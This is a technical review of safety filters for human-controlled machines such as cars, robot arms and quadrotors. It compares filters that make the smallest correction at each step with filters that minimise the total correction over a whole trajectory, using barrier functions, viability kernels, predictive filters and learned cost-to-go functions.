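# Stepwise least-change safety filters versus minimal deviation over a whole trajectory

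## Safety filters, safe sets and ways to measure a correction

A safety filter is a program that checks each command before it reaches a machine and changes any command that would compromise safety. The commands may come from another program or from a person steering, braking or moving a stick. When they come from a person, it also matters how much control the filter takes away. Most filters make the smallest change that keeps the machine safe at that instant. Some make a slight change early to avoid a large one later.

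*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over the Arizona desert in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a safety filter that the jets had carried since autumn 2014, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Few would call this correction intrusive, because the unconscious pilot was giving no deliberate commands for the filter to preserve.

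A driver who is awake and trying to go fast is a harder case. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 83 people in a realistic car-racing simulator, on a circuit with sharp corners where inexperienced drivers often brake too late and leave the track. A filter could wait until the last moment when the car can still make the corner, then take over the wheel and pedals. Or it could start adding a little braking earlier. The driver loses some control either way, so the question is which correction is less intrusive.

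### States that are acceptable now and already lost

The state of a machine is the set of numbers that suffices, together with the inputs still to come, to predict what it will do. In the car model that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use throughout *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* there are five: two for position, one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The input is whatever the controls can set at each instant, in this model the forward acceleration and the angular acceleration, both within limits. The dynamics are the rule that carries one state to the next:

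x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k)

At time step k, x_k is the state, u_human,k is the human command and u_k is the input the machine receives. The filter computes u_k from x_k and u_human,k. The correction is the difference between u_human,k and u_k, and it is zero whenever the filter leaves the human command unchanged.

Designers first define the constraint set, which holds the states that are acceptable in themselves. For the model car, these are the states with a position inside the track boundaries, a speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and a turn rate within bounds. Whether a state belongs to the set doesn't depend on what happens next. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so its state is still in the constraint set, but neither the driver nor the filter can prevent the crash.

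Stopping distance shows why. A car that brakes with deceleration a from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). If the wall is nearer than that, the car will hit it. From 100 miles per hour, with braking as strong as gravity, the stopping distance is about 100 metres, far more than two feet (0.6 metres). Solving for v gives √(2ad), the highest speed at which a car at distance d from the wall can still stop. Halving the distance therefore lowers that speed by about 30 per cent.

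The viability kernel, also called the maximal safe set, is the largest set of states from which some permitted input can keep the system in the constraint set forever. For the car, it consists of the states that satisfy v² ≤ 2ad and those in which the car is standing still or backing away. It depends on the brakes as well as the wall, since weaker brakes shrink it without changing the constraint set. On the race track of Wang and colleagues, the kernel's edge lies farther from the track boundary at higher speeds because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn away.

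A filter can guard any part of the constraint set that some controller can keep the machine inside forever, so it need not guard the whole kernel. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) notes that such a set is usually easy to find, but that finding a useful one is harder. For example, all the positions in which a robot stands still without touching anything form a safe set, but a robot confined to it could not do any work. Filters use sets smaller than the kernel mostly because the kernel is hard to compute. The standard numerical method lays a grid over the state space, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. The racing simulator in the study by Oh and colleagues supplied 133 numbers at each step, so they trained a neural network to approximate the boundary of the kernel.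 Training took more than three weeks on one machine, and there was no proof that the resulting boundary was correct.

### Two objectives

Once the safe inputs at each state are known, something has to pick one of them. A stepwise filter solves a fresh problem at every step k:

choose u_k to minimise ‖u_k − u_human,k‖², subject to safety

The double bars stand for the size of the difference when the input has several components, such as steering and braking. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the now standard version, a small optimisation problem that finds the least perturbation of a given command, and they call the result "minimally invasive". A whole-trajectory filter aims at a different quantity:

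choose u_0, u_1, …, u_(N−1) to minimise the sum of ‖u_k − u_human,k‖² over all N steps, subject to safety at every step

The two problems can have the same safety requirement and the same term inside the sum. Their solutions can still differ because the current input affects the state in which the next human command arrives. If a filter passes a permitted command unchanged, the system may a second later be in a state where the next commands need large corrections.

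The inputs that a stepwise filter applies are one candidate solution to the whole-trajectory problem. By definition, then, the smallest possible summed deviation can never exceed the stepwise filter's for the same safety requirement and starting state. The definition doesn't determine how large the gap is or how much of it a working filter can recover.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) compares a stepwise filter with a look-ahead filter in a simulation of a quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles. The first command was permissible, so the stepwise filter left it unchanged, while the look-ahead filter made a correction with a squared size of 0.72. Over the run's 90 steps, the squared corrections totalled 218.0 for the stepwise filter and 93.6 for the look-ahead filter, a reduction of 57 per cent. The best trajectory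 found offline totalled 74.4. The peak correction, the largest single correction in a run, was only 13 per cent smaller with the look-ahead filter, at about 3.3 metres per second squared compared with 3.7 (10.6 and 14.0 when squared).

The commands in that experiment came from a fixed formula that the designers knew in advance. With a person at the controls, the sum depends on commands the person has not yet given. Any whole-trajectory filter for people therefore minimises the present correction plus the *expected* future ones, and its performance is limited by how well it predicts what the person will do.

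### Three choices that often run together

The terms "least-restrictive" and "minimally invasive" sound alike but describe different properties. Hsu and colleagues call a filter "least-restrictive" if it overrides only those commands that would immediately take the machine out of the viability kernel. This allows the widest possible range of commands, but the definition doesn't limit how far the replacement may lie from what the person wanted. Ames and colleagues use "minimally invasive" to refer to the size of the present change. Neither property guarantees a small total change over a run. Much of the confusion clears up when one considers separately which set a filter guards, what it minimises, and whether it switches or adjusts.

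The safe set may be the viability kernel or a smaller set. A smaller set's boundary is further from the unsafe states, so choosing one is enough to make the filter intervene sooner.

The main quantities a safety filter might minimise are the present correction and the sum of corrections over the trajectory, though a filter may minimise neither and simply apply a manoeuvre that its designers chose beforehand. A predictive safety filter approves a command only if it can compute a safe continuation over a finite horizon, but the usual design still minimises only the next correction, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) note in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*. Such a filter may plan many steps ahead for safety without trying to limit how much it will change the person's later commands, so it can let the machine come very close to the boundary before making a large correction.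 Their remedy keeps the safety constraints and includes the next M corrections in the objective, with weights that the designer can set. Setting M to one gives the usual filter.

The last choice is between a switching filter, which replaces the human command with a fallback such as full braking, and an adjusting filter, which chooses a safe command near the one the person gave. The two can give the same result. When the car heading for the wall has reached v² = 2ad exactly, full braking is the only safe input left, so both filters apply it.

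A filter that guards the kernel may thus do nothing until the final instant. A last-moment filter is one of this kind: it leaves the person alone until the edge of the kernel and then takes over fully. But a stepwise filter may also act early, and the racing study shows it. Oh and colleagues gave one group of 29 drivers a last-moment filter and another group of 29 a stepwise filter, and built both on the same neural network, so that the two filters guarded the same approximate kernel. The stepwise one picked the command nearest to the driver's, subject to a limit on how fast the safety margin could shrink from one step to the next. It was active for 30.3 per cent of the driving time, against 19.7 per cent for the last-moment filter, and its average correction was 0.184 against 0.305. (Steering, throttle and brake each ran from −1 to 1, so the largest possible correction was about 3.5.)

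That stepwise filter acted early because it limited how fast the safety margin could shrink, not because it added up future corrections. Early and gentle action can come from such a limit, from a cautiously small safe set, or from an objective that counts later corrections. A trial in which the gentler filter does better is therefore evidence for whole-trajectory filtering only if the gentleness came from the objective. The comparison between the racing filters bears on late takeover versus early adjustment, but it does not compare minimizing the total correction with minimizing the correction at each step.

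### What to measure

Suppose one filter makes a correction of size 4 for one time step, and another makes a correction of size 1 for six steps. The person holds a steady command throughout, and both filters keep the machine safe.

| Measure | How to compute it | Size 4 for one step | Size 1 for six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak correction | Largest single correction in the run | 4 | 1 |
| Number of corrections | Count of separate interventions | 1 | 1 |
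| Duration | Time steps with a correction above zero | 1 | 6 |
| Cumulative correction, as sizes | Sum of the sizes | 4 | 6 |
| Cumulative correction, as squared sizes | Sum of the squares | 16 | 6 |
| Rate of change of the input | Sum of the squared changes in the applied input from one step to the next | 32 | 2 |

The late correction is shorter and has a smaller sum of sizes, while the early one has a lower peak, a smaller sum of squares and a lower rate of change. Squaring counts one correction of 4 the same as sixteen corrections of 1, so it assumes a preference for spreading corrections out that drivers may not share. A stepwise filter behaves the same whether it minimizes the deviation or its square, because at a single step the command with the smallest deviation also has the smallest squared deviation. For a whole-trajectory filter, the choice of measure changes what the filter does.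 Which measure should count is a question about people and cannot be settled by arithmetic.

Every "size" in the table also depends on a choice of units. A correction may combine a few degrees of steering with some pressure on the brake, and measuring both with one number requires deciding how much braking counts the same as a degree of steering. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made this choice explicit with a matrix of weights. Oh and colleagues scaled each control to the same range and weighted them equally, so moving the steering through its full range counted as much as moving the brake through its full range.

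Rate of change needs its own row because of chattering, the rapid alternation between the original command and the filter's correction near a boundary. The person pushes towards the boundary, the filter corrects the command, the original command becomes permissible again, and the cycle repeats. Each correction may be small and brief, but the ride can still be very uncomfortable. Oh and colleagues recorded the squared change in the applied input from step to step and the car's jerk, which is the rate of change of its acceleration and closer to what a passenger would feel.

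Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing filters by activation time and by the size of the change in control. They also consider whether a filter acts only near danger, and they measure the volume of the safe set, since a larger set leaves the person more room. A list of corrections contains neither of these last two measures, and both favour filters that wait until danger is near before intervening.

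The remaining measure is the person's reported sense of control. Oh and colleagues asked drivers to rate, on a five-point scale, the statement "I felt I was in control of the vehicle throughout the race" and a reversed one, that at times the vehicle was not doing what they wanted. They subtracted the second rating from 6 and averaged the result with the first. Reversed statements are a common way to catch people who give every item the same rating. They also argue, from earlier work in psychology, that agency lies in the match between intended and actual actions and so comes in degrees. If they are right, the sizes of the corrections should track drivers' ratings better than the number of interventions does.

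People also respond to being corrected. A driver who feels the brake come on may lift off the throttle, which makes the next correction smaller, or press harder, which makes it larger. In the quadrotor simulation, by contrast, the same state always produced the same command, whichever filter was running. Drivers under different filters will soon give different commands, so the size of a correction partly measures how the driver reacted to earlier ones.

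## How stepwise filters work and when they begin to act

The idea of leaving a control alone until it has to change is older than the safety filter. An early formal version comes from viability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how a system can stay within given limits. In *Heavy viable trajectories of controlled systems*, Aubin and Frankowska (1985) argued that the controls in systems such as economies and evolving species have a lot of inertia and change only when the system is about to break its limits. In one of their examples, a price can stay the same as long as total consumption fits within the available goods.

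Each value of the control has a "viability cell", the set of states in which that value can stay constant without taking the system out of its limits. A "heavy" trajectory holds the control constant inside the cell, however fast the state is moving. When the state leaves the cell, a "period of crisis" begins. The control then changes at each instant at the smallest rate that keeps the system within its limits, until the state lies in the viability cell of the control's current value. If no such change exists, the trajectory "dies".

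The rule for heavy trajectories minimises the control's change from its value a moment earlier, while a safety filter minimises its deviation from the human command. Both minimise only at the present instant and give no weight to what comes later. Aubin and Frankowska chose this deliberately. Optimal control theory adds up costs along a whole trajectory, which requires information about the future, and they wanted a rule that didn't need it. Their later paper, *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions* (1989), uses viability kernels to prove that suitable trajectories exist.

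### Switching at the last moment

The last-moment filter needs a number that reaches zero exactly at the edge of the viability kernel. Oh and colleagues start from a safety margin g(x). For their racing car it is the distance to the track boundary or to the nearest other car, whichever is smaller, and it is negative after a failure. The safety value function V then satisfies

V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }

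V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will meet from now on if every later input is the best available. For a car heading for a wall, it is the distance that would be left over after full braking, d − v²/(2a). The states with V(x) ≥ 0 make up the viability kernel. The filter is a switch:

u = u_human if V(x) > 0; otherwise u = the input that makes the next V as large as possible

The second half of the formula doesn't include the human command, so the filter takes over fully whether the driver is already braking at 90 per cent of what the corner requires or still has a foot on the throttle.

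The formula tests the current state, not the command. Since a real filter runs in steps, a command could take V from just above zero to below it before the next test. Testing the state that the command would produce prevents this. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) does so without computing V. It simulates the command for one step, samples many possible continuations from there, and passes the command if at least one is safe. If it finds none, it applies the next input of the last safe continuation it stored.

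Park and colleagues call a filter ε-restrictive if, whenever it overrides a command, the probability of drawing a safe continuation was at most ε. At ε = 0, the filter overrides only when no safe continuation exists, which is the ideal of acting at the last possible moment. A filter that draws finitely many samples can only approach this ideal, because it may miss a rare safe continuation and override a command unnecessarily.

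### Limiting how fast the margin may shrink

A barrier function h is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. Ames and colleagues trace the idea to the mathematician Nagumo, who showed in the 1940s that a system stays inside such a set exactly when h is not falling at the edge. This leaves open what should happen in the interior. Some later conditions required that h never fall anywhere, which keeps a system safe but also stops it from ever coming closer to the edge than it already is. The modern condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. In discrete time, as Autenrieb and colleagues write it, the filter solves

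choose u_k to minimise ‖u_k − u_human,k‖², subject to h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x_k)

with γ greater than 0 and at most 1. The parameter γ is the largest share of the margin that a single step may use up. With γ = 1 the next state only has to be inside the set. With γ = 0.1 at least nine tenths of the margin must remain after each step.

A simple example shows how this affects when correction begins. Suppose an operator directly sets a trolley's speed ten times a second and holds the stick at 0.5 metres per second towards a wall. Let h be the distance d to the wall in metres. A step at speed v shortens the distance by 0.1v, so the condition becomes v ≤ 10γd, a speed limit proportional to the distance.

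| γ | Distance at which correction begins | Time to impact at that point, at the commanded speed | Trolley speed one second later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cm | 0.1 s | 0 |
| 0.5 | 10 cm | 0.2 s | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 50 cm | 1 s | 0.17 m/s |
| 0.02 | 2.5 m | 5 s | 0.41 m/s |

In general, the filter begins correcting when the human command is using up the margin fast enough to exhaust it within 1/γ steps. Because this threshold is set in steps rather than seconds, a filter run ten times as often with the same γ begins to act when a tenth as much time remains.

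The size of the correction has a simple formula when the machine's inputs have no limits. For many machines the barrier condition is linear in the input and takes the form a·u ≥ b, where a and b depend on the current state. If the human command satisfies it, the filter passes the command. Otherwise the nearest permitted input is

u = u_human + (b − a·u_human) a/‖a‖²

The filter adds just enough correction to meet the condition, in the direction that raises h most per unit of input. If braking raises h more than steering does, most of the correction goes to the brake. The filter also moves the machine back towards the safe set after a small failure. For example, if noise or a modelling error has pushed h down to −1, the condition with γ = 0.1 requires h to be at least −0.9 at the next step.

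Designers can choose h in several ways. Oh and colleagues use V itself, so that the barrier filter guards the whole kernel. Their constraint is

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

where Q(x, u) is the smallest margin the machine will meet if it applies u now and the best inputs afterwards. In this formula γ is the share of the margin that must *remain*, so it equals one minus the γ of the trolley example, and a larger value means earlier action. At γ = 0 the filter changes a command only if it would take the car out of the kernel. As γ approaches 1, the filter allows almost no loss of margin. The safe set is the same in every case, so a designer can move the filter from late to early action without forbidding any state. A permitted input always exists as well, because the best available input has Q(x, u) = V(x).

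Oh and colleagues tested ten values between 0 and 0.9, each for ten minutes, with an automatic driving program in place of a person. Higher values gave smoother inputs and less jerk but a larger average correction. When they scaled the three measures to a common range and added them with equal weights, 0.7 scored best. They had already chosen 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. But equal weights are a convention, and a driving program may not respond to corrections as a person would.

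In their trial with people, the stepwise filter's average correction was smaller than the last-moment filter's. Acting earlier is an unlikely cause, because it raised the average correction in these runs with the program. The more likely cause is that the stepwise filter adjusted the driver's command instead of replacing it. The filter in the trial also didn't act very early. At 30 steps a second, a value of 0.7 starts the correction about a tenth of a second before the margin would run out at its current rate of loss, if the learned V is accurate.

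It wasn't accurate enough to trust everywhere. The safety results were unsatisfactory when the filter searched all combinations of steering, throttle and brake for the permitted one nearest the driver's command. Oh and colleagues therefore had the filter test 2,000 candidates on the straight line between the driver's command and the fallback input, and apply the permitted one closest to the driver's command. This correction is the smallest on that line, but a smaller one may exist off the line.

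### Keeping the next state in a precomputed set

Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, begin with the problem a designer would ideally solve: find the input nearest the user's that leaves some way of satisfying every constraint forever, whatever disturbances occur. Written out, this has infinitely many constraints. They replace them with one. Before the machine runs, they compute a set S with the property that from any state in S, some permitted input leads to another state in S for every disturbance within known bounds. While the machine runs, the filter solves

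choose u_k to minimise ‖u_k − u_human,k‖², subject to x_(k+1) ∈ S for every possible disturbance

A filter that passes any command whose next state is in the safe set S, no matter how near the edge, is equivalent to a barrier filter at γ = 1. When it starts correcting depends entirely on the size of S, which shrinks as disturbances grow. In a test on a robot arm, a user steered a 19-millimetre peg through passages 32 millimetres wide, which left 6.5 millimetres on each side. Allowing for position errors of up to 3 millimetres reduced this to about 3.5, and the filter corrected the user that much sooner. It also corrected any command that would have broken the arm's speed limit, even with no wall nearby.

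Obstacles complicate the calculation because a robot can pass a rectangle on any of four sides, so the safe region has no single simple shape. Chaubey and colleagues compute a separate set for each side, and at each step the filter uses the available side that allows the smallest correction. Their simulated maze had five rectangles and therefore twenty yes-or-no choices, four for each rectangle. In the worst case, each additional choice doubles the computation. In the simulation, finding a solution took an average of 1.81 milliseconds, compared with the 20 milliseconds available to a filter running 50 times a second.

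### Planning many steps and minimising one

A predictive safety filter computes its safe set as it goes. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built one for miniature remote-controlled cars, which people could also drive by hand. At every step it solves

choose u_0, …, u_(N−1) to minimise ‖u_0 − u_human‖², subject to the constraints at every planned step and x_N ∈ S_f

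The terminal set S_f contains states that a known controller can maintain indefinitely. For the miniature cars, these are states near the centre line, pointing forwards at a steady speed. The filter applies only u_0 and solves the problem again at the next step. If the model is correct, a solution will exist then too, because the filter can drop the first input from the old plan and add one input from the known controller at the end.

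The inputs u_1 to u_(N−1) appear in the constraints but not in the objective, so the planned continuation can use inputs as extreme as the machine allows. If the human command is safe only when full braking follows immediately, the filter still passes it unchanged, with an objective value of zero.

This filter can guard any state from which the machine can reach S_f within N steps. A longer plan or a larger S_f brings that region closer to the viability kernel, so the filter starts correcting later. Tearle and colleagues worked largely on enlarging S_f because the computer running the filter limits the length of the plan. If the plan is too short, the filter acts early for reasons unrelated to the person's comfort. Park and colleagues note that if the backup is to brake to a halt, the plan must last longer than the stopping time. With a one-second plan and brakes that reduce speed by 8 metres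 per second each second, such a filter cannot approve any speed above 8 metres per second, even on an empty road.

### No permitted input, large corrections and chattering

The worst failure occurs when a filter enforces only the raw constraint set. Suppose the rule is that the car's next position must be short of the wall. At 20 metres per second and ten steps a second, the car covers two metres per step, and full braking shortens that by only four centimetres. The filter passes every command until the car is about two metres from the wall, and then no input satisfies the rule, so the filter's optimisation has no solution.

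Designers avoid this by making the guarded quantity depend on speed as well as position. In a general method described by Ames and colleagues, the designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking, and defines h(x) as the smallest margin the machine would have while carrying out that manoeuvre from x. Under mild conditions the manoeuvre itself always satisfies the barrier condition, so a permitted input exists throughout the set. However, a less effective manoeuvre gives a smaller set. If h assumes braking in a straight line, for example, the filter will brake even when the driver was about to steer around the obstacle. Designers also commonly let the program violate the constraint at a penalty, which ensures that the filter always has an input to apply but removes the safety guarantee.

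*Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) avoids the problem by filtering the automation's contribution instead of the pilot's. Zero assistance is always a permitted input. The method assumes a well-trained pilot who can fly the aircraft stably without help, so it doesn't apply to a driver who would hit the wall unaided.

A filter that always has a permitted input may still be left with only drastic ones. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that a large correction can be dangerous as well as unpleasant. The safety guarantee depends on a model of the machine and a bound on the model's errors. Engineers usually obtain both from ordinary operation, so the bound may not hold for sudden, violent inputs.

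Rapidly alternating inputs have the same effect, so chattering can also weaken the guarantee. With a last-moment switch, V becomes positive again as soon as full braking has slowed the car a little, and the filter returns control to the driver. If the driver is still pressing the throttle, V falls back to zero and the filter brakes again. The input jumps between full throttle and full braking, possibly many times a second. A barrier filter with a small γ can avoid this. In the trolley example, the permitted speed falls smoothly, and the correction grows without switching off. Oh and colleagues add that people's commands are fairly smooth because they can turn a wheel or press a pedal only so fast, and a filter that stays close to those commands keeps some of that smoothness. Adjusting filters can still chatter, however, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues observed with the standard predictive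 filter.

Tearle and colleagues reduced these fluctuations by adding a penalty on changes in the planned inputs, weighted much less than the penalty on the correction itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues object that such a penalty also alters commands that were already safe. For example, if a person moves the controls quickly in open space, the filter smooths the movement even though there is no danger.

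### What stepwise filters can do without

A stepwise filter needs the machine's state, a safe set or a way to compute one, and the person's current command, but no forecast of the next command. Chaubey and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer it. They note that when assistance systems infer a person's goal and help carry it out, users often report a loss of control, because the system holds them to a strategy they may want to change. A stepwise filter has no inferred goal to enforce, so if a driver decides halfway through a corner to take a different line, the filter treats the new command like any other.

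Stepwise filters also usually need little computation. Enforcing a single barrier condition without input limits takes one line of arithmetic, and the maze filter used less than a tenth of its available time. The predictive filter needs more computation because it solves for a whole plan at every step, but it too can work without a model of the person.

Many drivers who approach a wall quickly are going to brake, and a last-moment filter has the further advantage of making no correction if they do so in time. A filter that acts earlier may correct some of them unnecessarily. This matters most for skilled drivers, who brake late deliberately. The disadvantage is that a last-moment filter leaves no safety margin. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, stops in 25 metres. If worn brakes deliver 10 per cent less, the car needs almost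 28 metres, and a filter that waits until the wall is 25 metres away will let the car hit it. Allowing for worn brakes or a wet road means acting sooner, and the filter will then brake for some drivers who would have stopped in time.

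## How whole-trajectory filters work and what they must know

Making the smallest correction at each step does not always give the smallest sum of squared corrections over the whole trajectory. Suppose a vehicle is travelling 4 metres per second above a speed limit that will apply four time steps from now. The operator's commands would hold its speed constant, a correction of size 1 reduces the speed by 1 metre per second, and the brakes can remove all 4 in a single step. A stepwise filter that keeps the vehicle in the viability kernel passes the first three commands, because the vehicle can still meet the limit after each of them. It then makes one correction of size 4, so the squared corrections add up to 16. Four corrections of size 1 would have met the same limit with a total of 4.

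The filter made the smallest correction it could at each step, and these corrections were 0, 0, 0 and 4. Explaining the extra 12 requires counting each input's later consequences as well as its immediate size.

### The price of passing a command

Autenrieb and colleagues do this with a standard tool of optimal control. They assume that the incoming command is a fixed function κ(x) of the state, so the squared correction at step k is

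ℓ(x_k, u_k) = ‖u_k − κ(x_k)‖²

and the cumulative cost J_N is the sum of these terms over N steps. They then define the optimal intervention cost-to-go, V∗(x). This is the smallest sum of squared corrections, from state x onwards, that any sequence of inputs can achieve while satisfying the barrier condition at every step. (It is unrelated to the safety value function V of the last-moment filter, which measures the distance from failure.) The price of an input is its Bellman residual:

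r∗(x_k, u_k) = V∗(x_(k+1)) − V∗(x_k) + ℓ(x_k, u_k)

The residual is the correction made now plus the change in the minimum future correction. It cannot be negative for any permitted input, because V∗(x_k) is already the minimum. A residual of zero means the input is the first step of an optimal plan.

In the speed-limit example, a vehicle that is e metres per second too fast with n steps left has V∗ = e²/n, because equal corrections at each step give the smallest sum of squares. The stepwise filter then has the following residuals.

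| Step | Correction | V∗ before | V∗ after | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.33 | 8 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The residuals add up to 12, which is exactly the excess. In general, when the residuals of a run are added, the intermediate values of V∗ cancel, and if no further corrections remain at the end, the sum is J_N minus the best achievable total. The one large correction has a residual of zero because nothing better was available by step 4, so all of the excess came from the three steps in which the filter did nothing.

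A stepwise filter is therefore already optimal when its residual is zero at every step. This happens when the person's commands never need correcting, when only one safe input exists at each state, or when the present input doesn't affect later corrections. It can also depend on how deviation is measured. If we add up the sizes of the corrections instead of their squares, the late correction and the early ones in the example both total 4, so every residual is zero. When steering around an obstacle, however, acting early can lower even this sum, because a vehicle that starts moving sideways earlier needs less sideways speed to clear the obstacle.

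V∗ sums corrections over an infinite horizon, so Autenrieb and colleagues have to assume that the total is finite. This assumption is reasonable for their quadrotor, which reaches a goal where its commands no longer need correcting. It fails when an operator keeps pushing the stick towards a wall, because each step then needs another correction and the total grows without limit under every filter. To handle such an operator, a designer has to stop counting corrections at some point or give later ones less weight.

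### A learned cost behind a hard barrier

Computing V∗ exactly would mean solving a long planning problem for every state the machine might reach. Autenrieb and colleagues instead train a neural network, W, to approximate it. From 800 starting points, an offline program searched for safe 90-step trajectories with small total corrections, and this gave them 7,619 states labelled with the lowest cost the program had found. While the machine runs, their filter solves

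choose u and δ ≥ 0 to minimise ½‖u − u_human‖² + (λ/2)δ²

subject to h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x_k)

and W(x_(k+1)) − W(x_k) + ‖u − u_human‖² ≤ η + δ

The first condition is the ordinary barrier condition, which the filter must always satisfy. The second limits the learned residual to a tolerance η. The filter may exceed this limit by any amount δ, called the slack, but incurs a penalty scaled by λ. In the quadrotor simulation, λ was 20 and η was zero.

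The objective still contains only the present correction, and the limit on the residual accounts for the future. If the stepwise filter's choice meets that limit, the new filter applies the same input. If it doesn't, the new filter chooses a different input, even when the incoming command is already permissible. Autenrieb and colleagues call this a preventive correction. The first correction in their quadrotor run was preventive. It reduced the learned residual from 2.04 to about 0.01, because it lowered the learned cost-to-go by almost as much as the correction's own penalty.

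A simpler design would minimise ℓ(x_k, u) + W(x_(k+1)) directly. The two designs respond differently to errors in W. If W is never wrong by more than ε, the simpler filter's total exceeds the optimum by at most 2Nε, which grows with the length of the run. For the filter with slack, the corresponding excess is at most

2ε + Nη + the sum of all the slack used

The error in W now counts only at the two ends of the run, but no limit on the slack is known in advance. Neither design is better in every case.

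Unlimited slack protects safety because a large enough δ always satisfies the second condition, so any input that the stepwise filter could apply remains available. Autenrieb and colleagues prove that their problem has a solution exactly when the stepwise filter's problem has one. Every input their filter applies also satisfies the barrier condition, so the machine stays in the safe set at every step, and the proof does not depend on W. As usual, the model must be correct and a permitted input must exist at every safe state. Under these assumptions, a badly trained W can make the filter more intrusive but not unsafe.

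There is no such guarantee about the size of the corrections. Adding up the second condition over a whole run gives

J_N ≤ W(x_0) − W(x_N) + Nη + the sum of all the slack used

Every term on the right is known once the run is over, so a designer can compare the bound with the stepwise filter's total from the same starting point. For the quadrotor run, the bound was 100.67 and the stepwise total was 218.0. Before the run, nobody knows how much slack the filter will use. If W is poor, the bound may exceed the stepwise total, and the filter may make many ineffective preventive corrections. Autenrieb and colleagues state that their bound does not guarantee an improvement.

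V∗ also depends on where the obstacles are, because it counts the corrections they will force. Alipour Shahraki and Lessard (2026), in *Constrained Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems*, avoid this dependence by computing the cost-to-go of the task alone, such as turning a spacecraft to a new attitude, as if there were no constraints. Barrier conditions then restrict the input at each step. A designer can change the constraints without recomputing anything, but the cost-to-go contains no information about the corrections they will later force. They note that performance can fall short of the optimum when the best path requires anticipating the constraints. A learned V∗ does account for future corrections, but only for the obstacles present in its training. All the quadrotor tests used the same two spheres in the same places. A car meets a new arrangement of obstacles every few seconds, so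 its W would have to take the arrangement as an input, or a planner would have to replace W.

### Planning the later corrections

The multi-step filter of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues is such a planner. Within the constraints of the standard predictive safety filter, it solves

choose u_0, …, u_(H−1) to minimise the sum of w(j)‖π(x_j) − u_j‖² for j = 0, …, M − 1

H is the number of planned steps, and M is the number of corrections included in the sum. π(x_j) is the command the controller would give in the planned state x_j. The weight w(j) can be the same for every step, or it can shrink with j if later corrections matter less or are harder to predict. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used 0.85 to the power j, so the tenth correction counts for 23 per cent as much as the first. They tried values of M up to 10. A larger M makes the filter intervene earlier, since it can lower the sum by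 correcting a command that is still safe.

The standard filter's proof that it can always extend its old plan by one step applies unchanged to the multi-step filter, for every disturbance within the assumed bound. The proof uses only the constraints, so it holds for any weights, any M and any prediction of the commands, however wrong. Like the learned filter, the multi-step filter uses its guesses about the future only in a part of the problem that cannot affect safety.

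The filter's potential gain depends on how far ahead it counts corrections. On Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' small drone, which received 25 commands a second, ten steps covered 0.4 seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds to stop, or more than 60 steps at the same rate. A learned cost-to-go covers the rest of the run without a long plan. In Autenrieb and colleagues' comparison, a predictive filter that counted 15 future corrections had to choose 45 numbers at every step, while the learned filter chose three. However, the predictive filter can account for an obstacle as soon as a sensor detects it.

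The multi-step objective also uses an approximation. The controller's reaction to the planned states depends on the plan, which the filter has not yet computed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore simulate the controller without the filter for M steps and use the resulting commands in place of π(x_j). If the controller is steering the drone across a boundary, some of those commands are for positions beyond it, which the filter will never let the drone reach. Repeating the simulation at every step keeps the error from building up, and with M equal to ten the drone was still much steadier near the boundary than with the standard filter.

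### Penalising abrupt inputs instead

The penalty that Tearle and colleagues added to their racing filter can look like another version of the same idea, because it too is a sum over the plan. With two weights, a and b, the filter minimises

a‖u_human − u_0‖² + b × the sum of ‖u_i − u_(i−1)‖² over the planned steps

where u_(−1) is the input the car received one step earlier. The second term measures how much the planned input changes, and the human command does not appear in it. This has a practical advantage: the filter needs no forecast of the driver. It can also bring some corrections forward. If the driver's command is safe only when full braking follows, the plan contains a sudden jump to full braking. The jump adds to the objective, so the filter has a reason to start braking a little now.

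But the penalty also alters safe commands. Suppose the steering is at 0, the driver turns it to 1 in open space, and a is ten times b. The filter minimises 10(1 − u)² + u² and applies 0.91, which is 9 per cent less than the driver commanded. If the driver holds the wheel there, the next correction is below 1 per cent, so the filter mainly affects quick, repeated movements. The multi-step objective leaves such movements unchanged in open space, because passing all the predicted commands is safe there and gives a total of zero.

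The rate penalty also does little to discourage a correction that is large but steady. If a filter held the brake at half force for ten seconds while the driver pressed the throttle, the penalty would count the change only once. This may be acceptable if the goal is a ride without jerks. But the penalty is an indirect way to reduce the total correction, and whether it does so depends on the manoeuvre.

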